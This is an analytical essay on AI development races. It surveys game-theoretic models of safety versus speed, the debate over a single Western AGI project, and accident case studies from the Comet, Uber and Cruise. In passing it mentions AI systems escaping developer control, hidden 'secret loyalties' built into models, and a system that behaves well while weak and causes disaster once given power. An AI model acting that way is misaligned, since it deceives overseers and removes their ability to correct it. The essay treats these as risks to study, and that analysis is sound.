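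Firms take excessive risks because a firm that overtakes its rival gains the full value of its own result, while society gains only the improvement over the rival's result. Suppose the rival's result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a firm can either have 0.5 for certain or toss a coin between 0 and 1. The coin toss raises the firm's expected reward from 0.25 to 0.5, but it raises the expected value of the better result only from 0.625 to 0.75. The firm gains 0.25 and society gains 0.125, because the other 0.125 comes from the rival's expected reward. If the gamble cost 0.2, the firm would still take it, and society would be worse off.

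Firms have too little incentive, rather than too much, to choose a method different from their rivals'. Suppose two firms try to solve a problem worth 1, each has a 50% chance of success, and each expects half the reward if both succeed. If they use the same method and always succeed or fail together, the chance that the problem gets solved is 50%. If one firm switches to an unrelated method with the same chance of success, this rises to 75%. Society gains 0.25, but the firm that switches gains only 0.125, since its rival gets the other half. If the unrelated method costs an extra 0.2, the firm won't switch, although society would be better off if it did.

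This doesn't contradict Bhattacharya and Mookherjee. Firms in this example would choose different methods if these cost nothing extra. Their methods stay too similar because using different ones is expensive and part of the benefit goes to the rival.

Companies that use the same method are likely to share its faults, so when someone discovers a fault, there may be no safer alternative. But total risk can be lower if their accidents coincide. In the earlier example of two systems with cautions of 0.9 and 0.8, total risk falls from 28% to 20% if the safer system fails only when the other does.

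Dasgupta and Maskin model only two firms, so their result doesn't cover the effect of adding a third. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Fewer competitors could therefore mean less wasted effort but also fewer alternatives if the most popular method turns out to be dangerous.

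### Contests that people can choose to enter

Contestants in the gambling models above can't stay out. In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model scientists who compete for a limited number of prizes and can sometimes opt out. Each scientist picks a project with some chance of success. The less likely a project was to succeed, the more valuable its success is, so the prizes go to the riskiest projects that work. Failed projects win nothing.

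When scientists compete for a single prize, a project's median chance of success in the model is 54% with two scientists, 33% with four and 16% with ten. The chance that every project fails still drops from 17% with two scientists to 7% with ten, because there are more attempts. Gross and Bergstrom consider some of this risk-taking useful because other incentives push scientists towards cautious, incremental work. They also find that even slight competition, with prizes for almost everyone, leads to considerable risk-taking.

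In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the abler of two scientists chooses the riskier projects, whereas in Hvide and Kristiansen's example the less able contestants gamble first. An able contestant in Hvide and Kristiansen's model has a good safe result to protect, while Gross and Bergstrom's abler scientist is more likely to succeed at any given project and so can take on harder ones. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether the strongest or the weakest AI companies will gamble more.

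To study optional entry, Gross and Bergstrom suppose that any successful project earns a reward of 1 from a specialist journal. An elite journal pays an extra β but has room for only some of the scientists. If the field is large and competition is weak enough for some to stay out, an entrant must expect the same reward as somebody who plays completely safe:

p(1 + β) = 1, so p = 1/(1 + β)

Scientists keep entering until the successful entrants fill the available places. With room for a quarter of all scientists, the results are:

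| Extra reward, β | Share who enter | Entrants' chance of success | Share of all projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

A larger prize attracts more entrants, and the added competition pushes each of them towards riskier projects. Up to β = 3, where the last scientists stop playing safe, a larger prize leaves no one better off on average, because the higher chance of failure offsets the gain.

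The number of competitors depends partly on the size of the prize. If a growing prize both draws more companies into frontier AI and makes them gamble more, crowded races will look riskier than uncrowded ones even if crowding causes only part of the difference. Capping the number of companies would then leave some of the pressure to gamble, because the remaining companies would still be competing for the same prize.

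## Close rivals, distant laggards and cautious entrants

A new competitor may be close to the leader or far behind. It may be unusually careful, or come from splitting an existing project in two. These differences can have opposite effects on safety, so the number of competitors alone is a poor guide to how safe a race is.

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If every team's enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of its only rival, the leader's safety level is 0.8.

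| Change to the field | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| A new rival joins, 0.1 behind the leader | 0.2 |
| A new rival joins, 0.6 behind the leader | 0.8 |
| The leader splits into two equally able teams, both still ahead of the old rival | 0 |

The split is so damaging because the slightest lead decides this race, so evenly matched teams keep trying to get ahead by each taking less care than the other, until neither takes any. If luck also played a part, they would remain somewhat cautious. The distant newcomer changes nothing because it could win only by being so careless that winning would hardly be worth it.

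### A rival level with the leader

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that closely matched rivals are the most tempted to race. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they are almost level and catastrophe isn't much worse than losing, but both pause if catastrophe is bad enough.

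Each state in that model chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can observe each other and change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety work can handle, and it rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen, which would permanently end both firms' profits.

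Firms that pace keep level with the threshold instead of racing past it. Let a racing firm advance by one unit a year and the threshold by g units. Each unit raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β, which is smaller than α. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. The results are then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
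- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race instead of pace. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The upper limit is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down, so a firm that slows down loses the full value of its own progress.

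If α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, a year of racing raises a firm's profit by roughly 20% and lowers its rival's by roughly 10%, while safety work progresses half as fast as a racing firm. The limits are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. If safety work progressed 80% as fast as a racing firm, the limits would fall to 2% and 4%, so faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But the firms count only their own lost profits. With limits of 5% and 10%, they would race at a hazard of 4% a year, which adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years.

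Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The firms can keep pacing together if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing.

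An evenly matched rival can even make the frontier safer here. By the same equations, a lone firm would race at any hazard below 10%, because no rival's progress would cancel half of its gain from speed, while two evenly matched firms might pace at any hazard above 5%. This result assumes that a lone firm's profit grows as fast with capability as a competitor's, but a monopolist whose customers have no alternative may have less reason to hurry.

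### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no risk. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore gains a lead equal to (1 − g) times the lag by the time its rival can react.

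With the numbers above and a discount rate of 25% a year, pacing at a hazard of 6% can hold only if the lag is shorter than about 13 months. At 5.5%, the limit is about six months. Below 5%, pacing can't hold at any lag, and above 10%, it can hold at every lag. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag. The case for this is probably stronger than their model implies, because the model assumes that an undeployed AI system can't cause a disaster, while a real one could be stolen or escape its developers' control.

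### A rival that is behind

In the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader has to decide whether to wait. If the leader is at the safety threshold, waiting means pacing while the follower closes the gap, after which both firms pace together.

Whether the leader slows down can depend on how far behind the follower is. At a hazard of 7.5% a year, slowing down isn't worthwhile for its own sake, so the leader does it only to reach the safe period that begins once the follower catches up. In the running example, the leader waits if the follower is less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work behind. If the follower is further back, the safe period would start too late to be worth waiting for, and the leader races forever. At a hazard of 6%, the leader waits only if the gap is less than about half a year. Above 10%, it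 slows down however large the gap is.

A leader that is already slightly above the threshold may race a little further before stopping if the hazard starts small and grows with distance above the threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the follower catches up while the leader is stopped, and both firms wait for safety work to reach them before pacing together. If safety work is too far behind, the leader never stops.

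A distant laggard can therefore make a leader less careful in this model, but has no effect in the 2013 model. The laggard does not cause accidents itself in either model. Danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most capable firm, so a follower adds none directly while it remains behind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, deals with laggards that can do harm. In its model, two states learn about a technology in three stages, and the technology is perfectly safe at the third. Before then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, its enmity.

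Suppose one state has reached the second stage and the other only the first. The laggard's best option is the first-stage technology, and each attempt to use it has a 3% chance of winning the race and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader can build something just as powerful with more understanding, so each of its attempts has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

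Whether the laggard gambles depends on how much it minds losing. If it expects to lose anyway and its enmity is 0.9, winning would leave it 0.9 better off than losing, and a disaster only 0.1 worse off. An attempt is worth 0.03 × 0.9 − 0.11 × 0.1, or 0.016, so it gambles. With enmity of 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.04, so it waits.

Solving the full model with these chances, and with each state 1% likely to reach its next stage in any period, gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

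| Enmity | One state a stage behind | Both at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

When enmity is low, the race is at least as safe with a laggard as with evenly matched rivals. When enmity is high, the laggard is the main source of danger, and letting it catch up would make everyone safer because it could then compete with technology it understands. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, so the dangerous laggard is hostile and just capable enough to have some hope of winning. Such a laggard can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may try to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

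Stafford, Trager and Dafoe extend the model to three states. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the laggards' older technology is weak. Three evenly matched states are safest when enmity is high and the older technology works well. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. The paper suggests that reducing enmity may work better than having outsiders help laggards catch up, which it doesn't recommend. In the model, less enmity never increases the danger.

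Laggards also have a reason to choose riskier research methods, even when safety is not at stake. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a long race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), players can change how much the lead fluctuates but not its average movement. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

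An example from the last stage of a race shows why. Suppose the leader is two units ahead and both firms expect the same further progress. That progress has a standard deviation of 1 unit with a familiar method and 3 with an untried one. If both use the familiar method, the laggard wins 8% of the time. If the laggard switches to the untried method, it wins 26% of the time. If the leader switches too, the laggard's chance rises to 32%, so the leader does better to keep the familiar method.

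A failed gamble often hurts only the lab that took it, so whether a laggard endangers others depends on what it can deploy at its current level. Its distance from the leader doesn't show what that is.

### The case for a cautious entrant

Some competitors join a race because they think it is dangerous, and Anthropic is the best-known example in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed. When many organisations can build powerful AI, the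 danger depends on how they train and test it, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

A cautious entrant could make the outcome safer by winning, by influencing its rivals or by producing safety research that others use. The first two are easy to compare. Let p be its chance of winning, s_c its caution and s̄ the average caution of the others, and suppose that it takes an equal share of each rival's chances. If its arrival lowers the others' caution by d, the winner's expected safety changes by

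p(s_c − s̄) − (1 − p)d

With p = 0.2, s_c = 0.95 and s̄ = 0.85, the selection effect is a gain of two percentage points. Added pressure cancels this gain if it makes the others 2.5 points less careful. If the newcomer instead makes them 2.5 points more careful, the total gain is four points. An entrant with a modest chance of winning therefore does most of its good or harm by changing how careful its rivals are. The gain from selection also disappears if the entrant's own caution falls to the others' average.

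Total risk falls only if the entrant's influence or research removes more danger from other projects than its own project adds.

#### Influence on rivals

People who hope a cautious developer will improve its rivals' behavior point out that its example makes lower standards harder to defend. In the online discussion *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one participant argues that if one company developed AI safely and still made money, regulators and the public could hold the others to the same standard. The company might also alarm everyone by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to power-seeking AI.

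A critic in the same discussion saw no race to the top, arguing that companies had published little safety research that competitors could use in products, and that sharing it would reveal valuable secrets. The critic also thought that existing safety frameworks were weak and that some developers had none. A dozen companies have since published or updated a framework, which is some evidence of imitation, though publishing a framework is easier than slowing development to follow it.

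An entrant that refuses to cut corners can also make the winner less safe if it is only moderately ahead. In the 2013 example, enmity is 0.5 and the winner's safety is 0.8. If a newcomer joins that everyone knows will keep its safety at 1, and its capability is 0.3 above the old leader's, the old leader can still beat it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.7. The old leader prefers to do this because it values the newcomer's safe victory at only 0.5, so the winner ends up less safe than before. If the newcomer's advantage is only 0.1, its entry makes no difference. If the advantage is 0.5 or more, nobody finds it worthwhile to overtake the newcomer, and the winner is completely safe.

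#### Research that others use

Safety research can help even if the entrant never wins. But if the research makes a dangerous technology somewhat safer, rivals may use that technology when they would otherwise have waited. In an example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold back if each use of the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. Below about 17%, they deploy it at every stage of the race. Research that lowered this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Once the states are already deploying their most powerful versions, which happens sooner when enmity is high, any further improvement makes the race safer.

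#### Pressure on the entrant

A cautious company at the frontier needs investors, customers and chips, all of which become more expensive if it falls behind. It is under the same pressure that it puts on others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, and that it is now dropping a "veneer of safety".

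Amodei has also changed his position, writing in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. So the leading advocate of a race to the top thinks it can't handle the danger by itself. His change of view doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to enter, since its rivals might have raced just as hard without it.

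Nobody can observe the race that would have happened without Anthropic, so the sign of d is unknown. The argument for entering is strongest when the others would race anyway, because a newcomer then adds little pressure, and weakest when the newcomer turns a comfortable lead into a close contest.

### One project instead of several

In models where rivals divide a fixed pool of resources, merging projects shifts resources from speed to safety, as the example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed. But some proposals for merging have a different aim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a US congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Such a program would end the competition between American companies so that the United States could beat China.

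The fullest treatment of the question is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They conclude that the effect of centralising is very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that it would be harmful because it concentrates power.

#### Racing and security

A single Western project would have no Western competitors, but Hadshar and Davidson expect this to help less than it might seem. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could reduce racing between companies that stay separate. A merger would also remove the reasons competing companies have to examine one another's systems and publish safety work.

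Centralising American development could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by centralising too. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

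A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. It would also be a more tempting target, so thieves might attack earlier and with more resources. Forethought thinks centralising would probably make it harder for most thieves to steal a model, but is less sure that it would stop China.

#### How many chances to fail

Critics replied that the essay had overlooked a simpler argument. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one critic compares each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody hurries, and one dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five independent projects each have a 90% chance of producing a safe system, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 41%, compared with 10% for a single project.

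One of the essay's authors answered that one good project might instead save the rest, by solving the safety problem or by showing others how to detect dangerous systems. If each of five independent projects has a 40% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%, compared with 40% for a lone project. But if every project has to succeed, the chance that all five do is only 1%.

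The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a safe system can protect people from a dangerous one. The critic thinks that attack is easier than defence, and that most workable defences amount to central control of AI anyway. The essay's author expects one good project to matter more at present, but accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons of mass destruction. Both could be right about different periods, in which case having several projects would be useful for developing safety methods but dangerous for deploying the most powerful systems.

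#### Power and unchecked mistakes

Forethought gives most weight to the risk that a single project would misuse its power. Such a project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose misconduct, and little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its staff could more easily build in secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI serve a small group. Close ties with the government would remove another independent centre of power, and all these conditions would make a coup easier. A government could impose checks on the project and later remove them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling useful products to survive.

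This conclusion depends on how the dangers compare. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say that a higher figure could change their answer. The dangers also overlap, because a project that loses control of its AI leaves no person or group in charge of it.

A single project would remove the unilateralist's curse, but it would also have nobody to catch its honest mistakes. In the earlier example, a majority vote was much safer than a single decision-maker because it combined several independent judgements. Giving outside evaluators a veto over the merged project could preserve some of that advantage, if they really are independent of it.

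#### Arrangements in between

AI development could be only partly centralised. Forethought describes a project that would carry out only the initial, most expensive stage of training and test the resulting models for safety. It would then give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell. Alternatively, companies could keep building their own models but need a central body's approval to train much more capable ones.

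Later work considers a project shared between countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might in practice become a world government, and that this makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to run the project, under an arrangement with an end date and benefits for the countries left out. In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discusses Intelsat, through which countries shared communications satellites, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. A coalition would spread power more widely than one national project, but several governments would have to agree before it could slow down or stop.

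Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a leading company's power by making it sell rivals its older models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. This would keep rivals close enough to check the leader. In the 2013 model, however, a leader can be careful because it is ahead. The sales would shorten that lead, so a government that required them would probably also need a common safety rule.

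## When carelessness removes an entrant before it can win

Skipping safety work helps an entrant only if it is still in the race at the end. An accident can remove the entrant before then if it happens early, people notice it and can trace its cause, and the entrant responsible bears the loss.

### How likely elimination has to be

Let q be the chance that an accident eliminates a careless entrant before the finish. Suppose n entrants are equally able and only one of them skips safety work. In a fully decisive race, the careless entrant wins whenever it survives, so its chance of winning is 1 − q. If it were as careful as the others, its chance would be 1/n. Carelessness therefore lowers its chance of winning if

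q > 1 − 1/n

The threshold is lower when luck plays a part, because speed then brings less advantage. Let each careful entrant finish at a random time, at the same average rate, and let the careless one work f times as fast. It would win with probability f/(f + n − 1) if it never had an accident. Multiplying this by 1 − q and comparing the result with 1/n shows that carelessness backfires if

q > (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/f)

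| Entrants | Luck matters, 10% faster | Luck matters, 50% faster | Fully decisive race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 7% | 27% | 80% |
| 10 | 8% | 30% | 90% |

A small chance of elimination is enough to cancel a small gain in speed, unless the race is fully decisive. The chance needed to cancel the gain rises with the number of entrants, because a careful entrant in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway and so gives up less by risking elimination.

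Even when each careless entrant is less likely to win than a careful one, the winner may still be careless. Suppose ten careless entrants and one careful one compete in a decisive race, and each careless entrant has an independent 80% chance of elimination. The careful entrant wins only if all ten drop out, which happens 11% of the time. Each careless entrant wins about 9% of the time, so the careful one has the best individual chance. But a careless entrant wins 89% of races, so survivorship bias would make carelessness look like the better strategy.

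A longer race gives accidents more time to happen. Suppose a careless entrant works 50% faster and faces a 10% yearly hazard of elimination. If a careful entrant needs three years to finish, the careless one needs two, and its chance of being eliminated before it finishes, q, is 18%. If the careful entrant needs 15 years, the careless one needs ten, and q rises to 63%. Against one careful rival in a decisive race, carelessness stops being an advantage when the careful route takes more than about ten years. Against four, the threshold is 24 years.

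An entrant can survive an accident and still lose the race because of it. A company that is a year ahead can still win after a six-month suspension, but a two-year suspension has much the same effect as elimination.

### Which habits spread

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors, uses evolutionary game theory to model which habits spread when developers copy whoever does well. In such models, strategies that earn more become more common.

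Two players take W steps towards a prize B. At each step, a player either pays the cost of acting safely or acts unsafely and moves f times as fast. The players also earn income at each step from the products they have built so far, and the faster player gets a larger share. An unsafe player may lose its income for a step if somebody discovers what it is doing.

Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, starting safely and then copying their rival's previous move. A player that is always unsafe has a probability pᵣ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time has half that probability.

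In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. The table gives each player's average winnings per step, as a multiple of B/W:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | (1 − pᵣ)f | (1 − pᵣ)f/2 |

Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones if pᵣ > 1 − 1/f. But safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3f).

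If unsafe players are 50% faster, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, unsafe play spreads even though all the players would earn more if everyone were safe. With five players, the lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player who wins the prize.

The upper limit is so high partly because a safe player gets no prize even when its unsafe rival has a setback. In a real race, the careful company could then win. If setbacks are independent and a lone survivor takes the whole prize, the two limits become 58% and 59%. That leaves almost no range in which unsafe play spreads even though it makes the developers worse off, so the result for short races depends heavily on what happens to the prize after an accident.

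#### Long races

In a long race, the income along the way matters more than the prize. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per step, shared between the players. Spread over 100 steps, the prize comes to 100 per step, but over a million steps it comes to only 0.01. When the probability of a setback is 60%, unsafe play dominates the short race, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies dominate the long one.

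This effect differs from the growing chance of elimination calculated earlier, since pᵣ here doesn't depend on the number of steps. The long race favours safety because arriving first is worth little compared with the income a setback would destroy. An AI company with large, steady sales has a similar reason to avoid accidents, unless it expects the final prize to be much larger than those sales.

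Han and colleagues also find that safe play can spread in a long race when unsafe play would earn the developers more, and conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This advice is weaker because they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public, and because their payoff table omits setbacks for conditionally safe players when they copy an unsafe rival.

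In their example, if nobody detects unsafe behaviour, conditionally safe play spreads when the risk pᵣ is above 25%, although safety benefits the developers only when pᵣ is above 50%. Both thresholds would be 50% if conditionally safe players faced the same setbacks as the rivals they copy. Even when detection is common, safe play can still spread at risks low enough for unsafe play to earn more.

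In another version, a setback also destroys some of the safe rival's earnings. This doesn't change the limits in a short race, because a safe player facing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In a long race without detection, always-safe play normally beats always-unsafe play when pᵣ is above 64%, but this limit rises to 74% if the safe rival loses everything too.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) varied who competes with whom. The results hardly changed when every player had the same number of rivals, but unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many rivals and most had few. Leading AI companies mostly compete with all the others, so their situation is closer to the first arrangement.

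All of these players are simulated, although people and AI models have played race games in experiments. Imitation also needs many races, or at least many rounds. AI companies can copy one another's successful product launches, but there are no winners of earlier AGI races for them to learn from.

### When everyone shares the ruin

A catastrophe that ruins everybody doesn't put its author at a disadvantage. This is the case in David Tan's two-player model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the cost of a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deployment, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe and s, as before, the chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

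Deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − s)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so a player deploys first if sV > I.

If the prize is 100, deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 500, then deploying first is worth −30 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100. Each player therefore hurries to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows, because a larger loss makes deployment less worthwhile without making either player more willing to wait.

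The size of the catastrophe matters again if waiting lowers the risk. If the rival would deploy later, with a 95% chance of safety, holding back would be worth −25. That is better than the −30 from deploying now, so the player would wait.

#### Making the loss private

A charge that falls only on the deployer restores the reason to wait. If the deployer of an unsafe system owes an extra amount L, deploying first is worthwhile only if

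sV > I + (1 − s)L

Tan sets L at 2D, or 1,000 in the example, so that the deployer takes account of both players' losses. A charge of D, or 500, would be enough to stop players from deploying when they expect a loss from deploying even without the charge. With these numbers, any charge above 350 would make them wait. For more than two players, the full charge would be D times the number of players, plus the harm to everyone outside the race.

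No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that companies deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Because they would lose the deposit whether or not a disaster occurred, it could be much smaller than a penalty for causing one. In the example, a certain loss of 200 deters a player as much as a 20% chance of losing 1,000. But a company might still decide that winning is worth losing the deposit.

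Sharing the prize also delays deployment. In this example, giving the loser about 48% of the prize would delay it as much as the charge of 2D does.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself. Even if both players came to think a catastrophe would do more harm than they had thought, that harm, D, would still cancel out. A player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's might even hurry more, to keep the rival from deploying. The disaster would help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability.

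### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, became the first jet airliner in passenger service in May 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta a year later, killing 43 people. Two more broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56. Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, and a redesigned version returned to airline service four years later.

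These accidents were early and visible, and they cost de Havilland its lead. But the company was not careless by the standards of its time. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland designed the cabin for 2.5 times the normal pressure difference, when the rules required twice. The court found no negligence by any party.

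De Havilland's main mistake was in a test of how long the cabin would last. By September 1953, a section of cabin had survived 18,000 cycles of pressure, well above the 10,000 flights the company expected from each aircraft. But the company had earlier tested the same section at twice the normal pressure. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the earlier test made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue, the cracking caused by repeated loads. When investigators tested a complete aircraft in a water tank, its cabin failed after 3,060 real and simulated flights. The two aircraft lost over the Mediterranean had made 1,290 and 900 flights.

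The riskiest decision was to resume passenger flights after the first Mediterranean crash. The airline had grounded its Comets, and a committee that included the manufacturer and the regulator had ordered many modifications without finding the cause. The minister let flights resume on the advice of two safety boards, and another Comet crashed 16 days later.

The Comet lost its lead more because of its novelty than because of carelessness. It flew twice as high as existing airliners, with a pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air about 50% greater than usual, and neither its makers nor its regulators understood what this would do to the metal. Early accidents can therefore eliminate a careful pioneer as well as a careless one.

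*De Havilland Comet*, a history of the aircraft on MiGFlug's company blog, says its rival Boeing also learned a great deal from the Comet. Boeing's 707 entered service in 1958, the same year as the redesigned Comet, and took over the market. The 707 was also larger, so it might have outsold the Comet even without the delay.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Carelessness is easier to establish in Uber's case. In March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the car's human operator as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them alert, and it blamed an inadequate safety culture for all three failures. *U.S. Safety Agency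 Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (Insurance Journal, 2019) quotes the agency's chairman as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

Yet Uber kept the programme for more than two and a half years after the crash, then sold it to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020. The crash was probably only part of the reason for the sale, because the programme was expensive and had no profitable service to pay for it.

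Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, also survived for a time after its worst accident. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended its driverless permits. According to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*, Cruise was resuming operations when GM withdrew in December 2024.

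GM (2024) attributed its withdrawal to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. This explanation is plausible, although a company has reasons to play down an embarrassing accident. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million. The accident added to these problems by interrupting Cruise's service while Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept operating.

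The accidents at Uber and Cruise brought delay and expense, and both owners later decided to stop paying. Carelessness clearly contributed to Uber's difficulties, while money seems to have mattered more for Cruise. Waymo's survival fits the view that caution helps a company survive, but any competent company with a rich and patient owner might also have survived.

Passengers, crew and a pedestrian died, so the harm wasn't limited to the companies, even though it didn't ruin their rivals.

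### Which AI accidents would come in time

Many ordinary AI failures resemble the robotaxi accidents. If a model leaks customers' data, deletes their files or gives them dangerous medical advice, the harm appears soon after release and the victims know whom to blame. A very careless developer might lose so much money or trust that it has to drop out.

Other accidents would be harder to trace. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which company's model had helped. A cyberattack could involve several models as well as ordinary software. In such cases, the developer might escape most of the consequences.

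The most dangerous failures could come too late to affect the race. A system might behave well while it has little power and cause a disaster only after people give it control of something important. If it gets that control because its developer has won, the disaster can't change who won. The Comet's cabin was weak from the first flight, but the weakness took roughly 1,000 flights to destroy an aircraft. If the race to build jet airliners had ended after 500 flights, the Comet would have won.

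For an early accident to remove a careless entrant, someone also has to respond to it. De Havilland lost its lead because the government could withdraw the Comet's certificate. If no government has a comparable power over AI, an early accident might leave the race much as Tan predicts.

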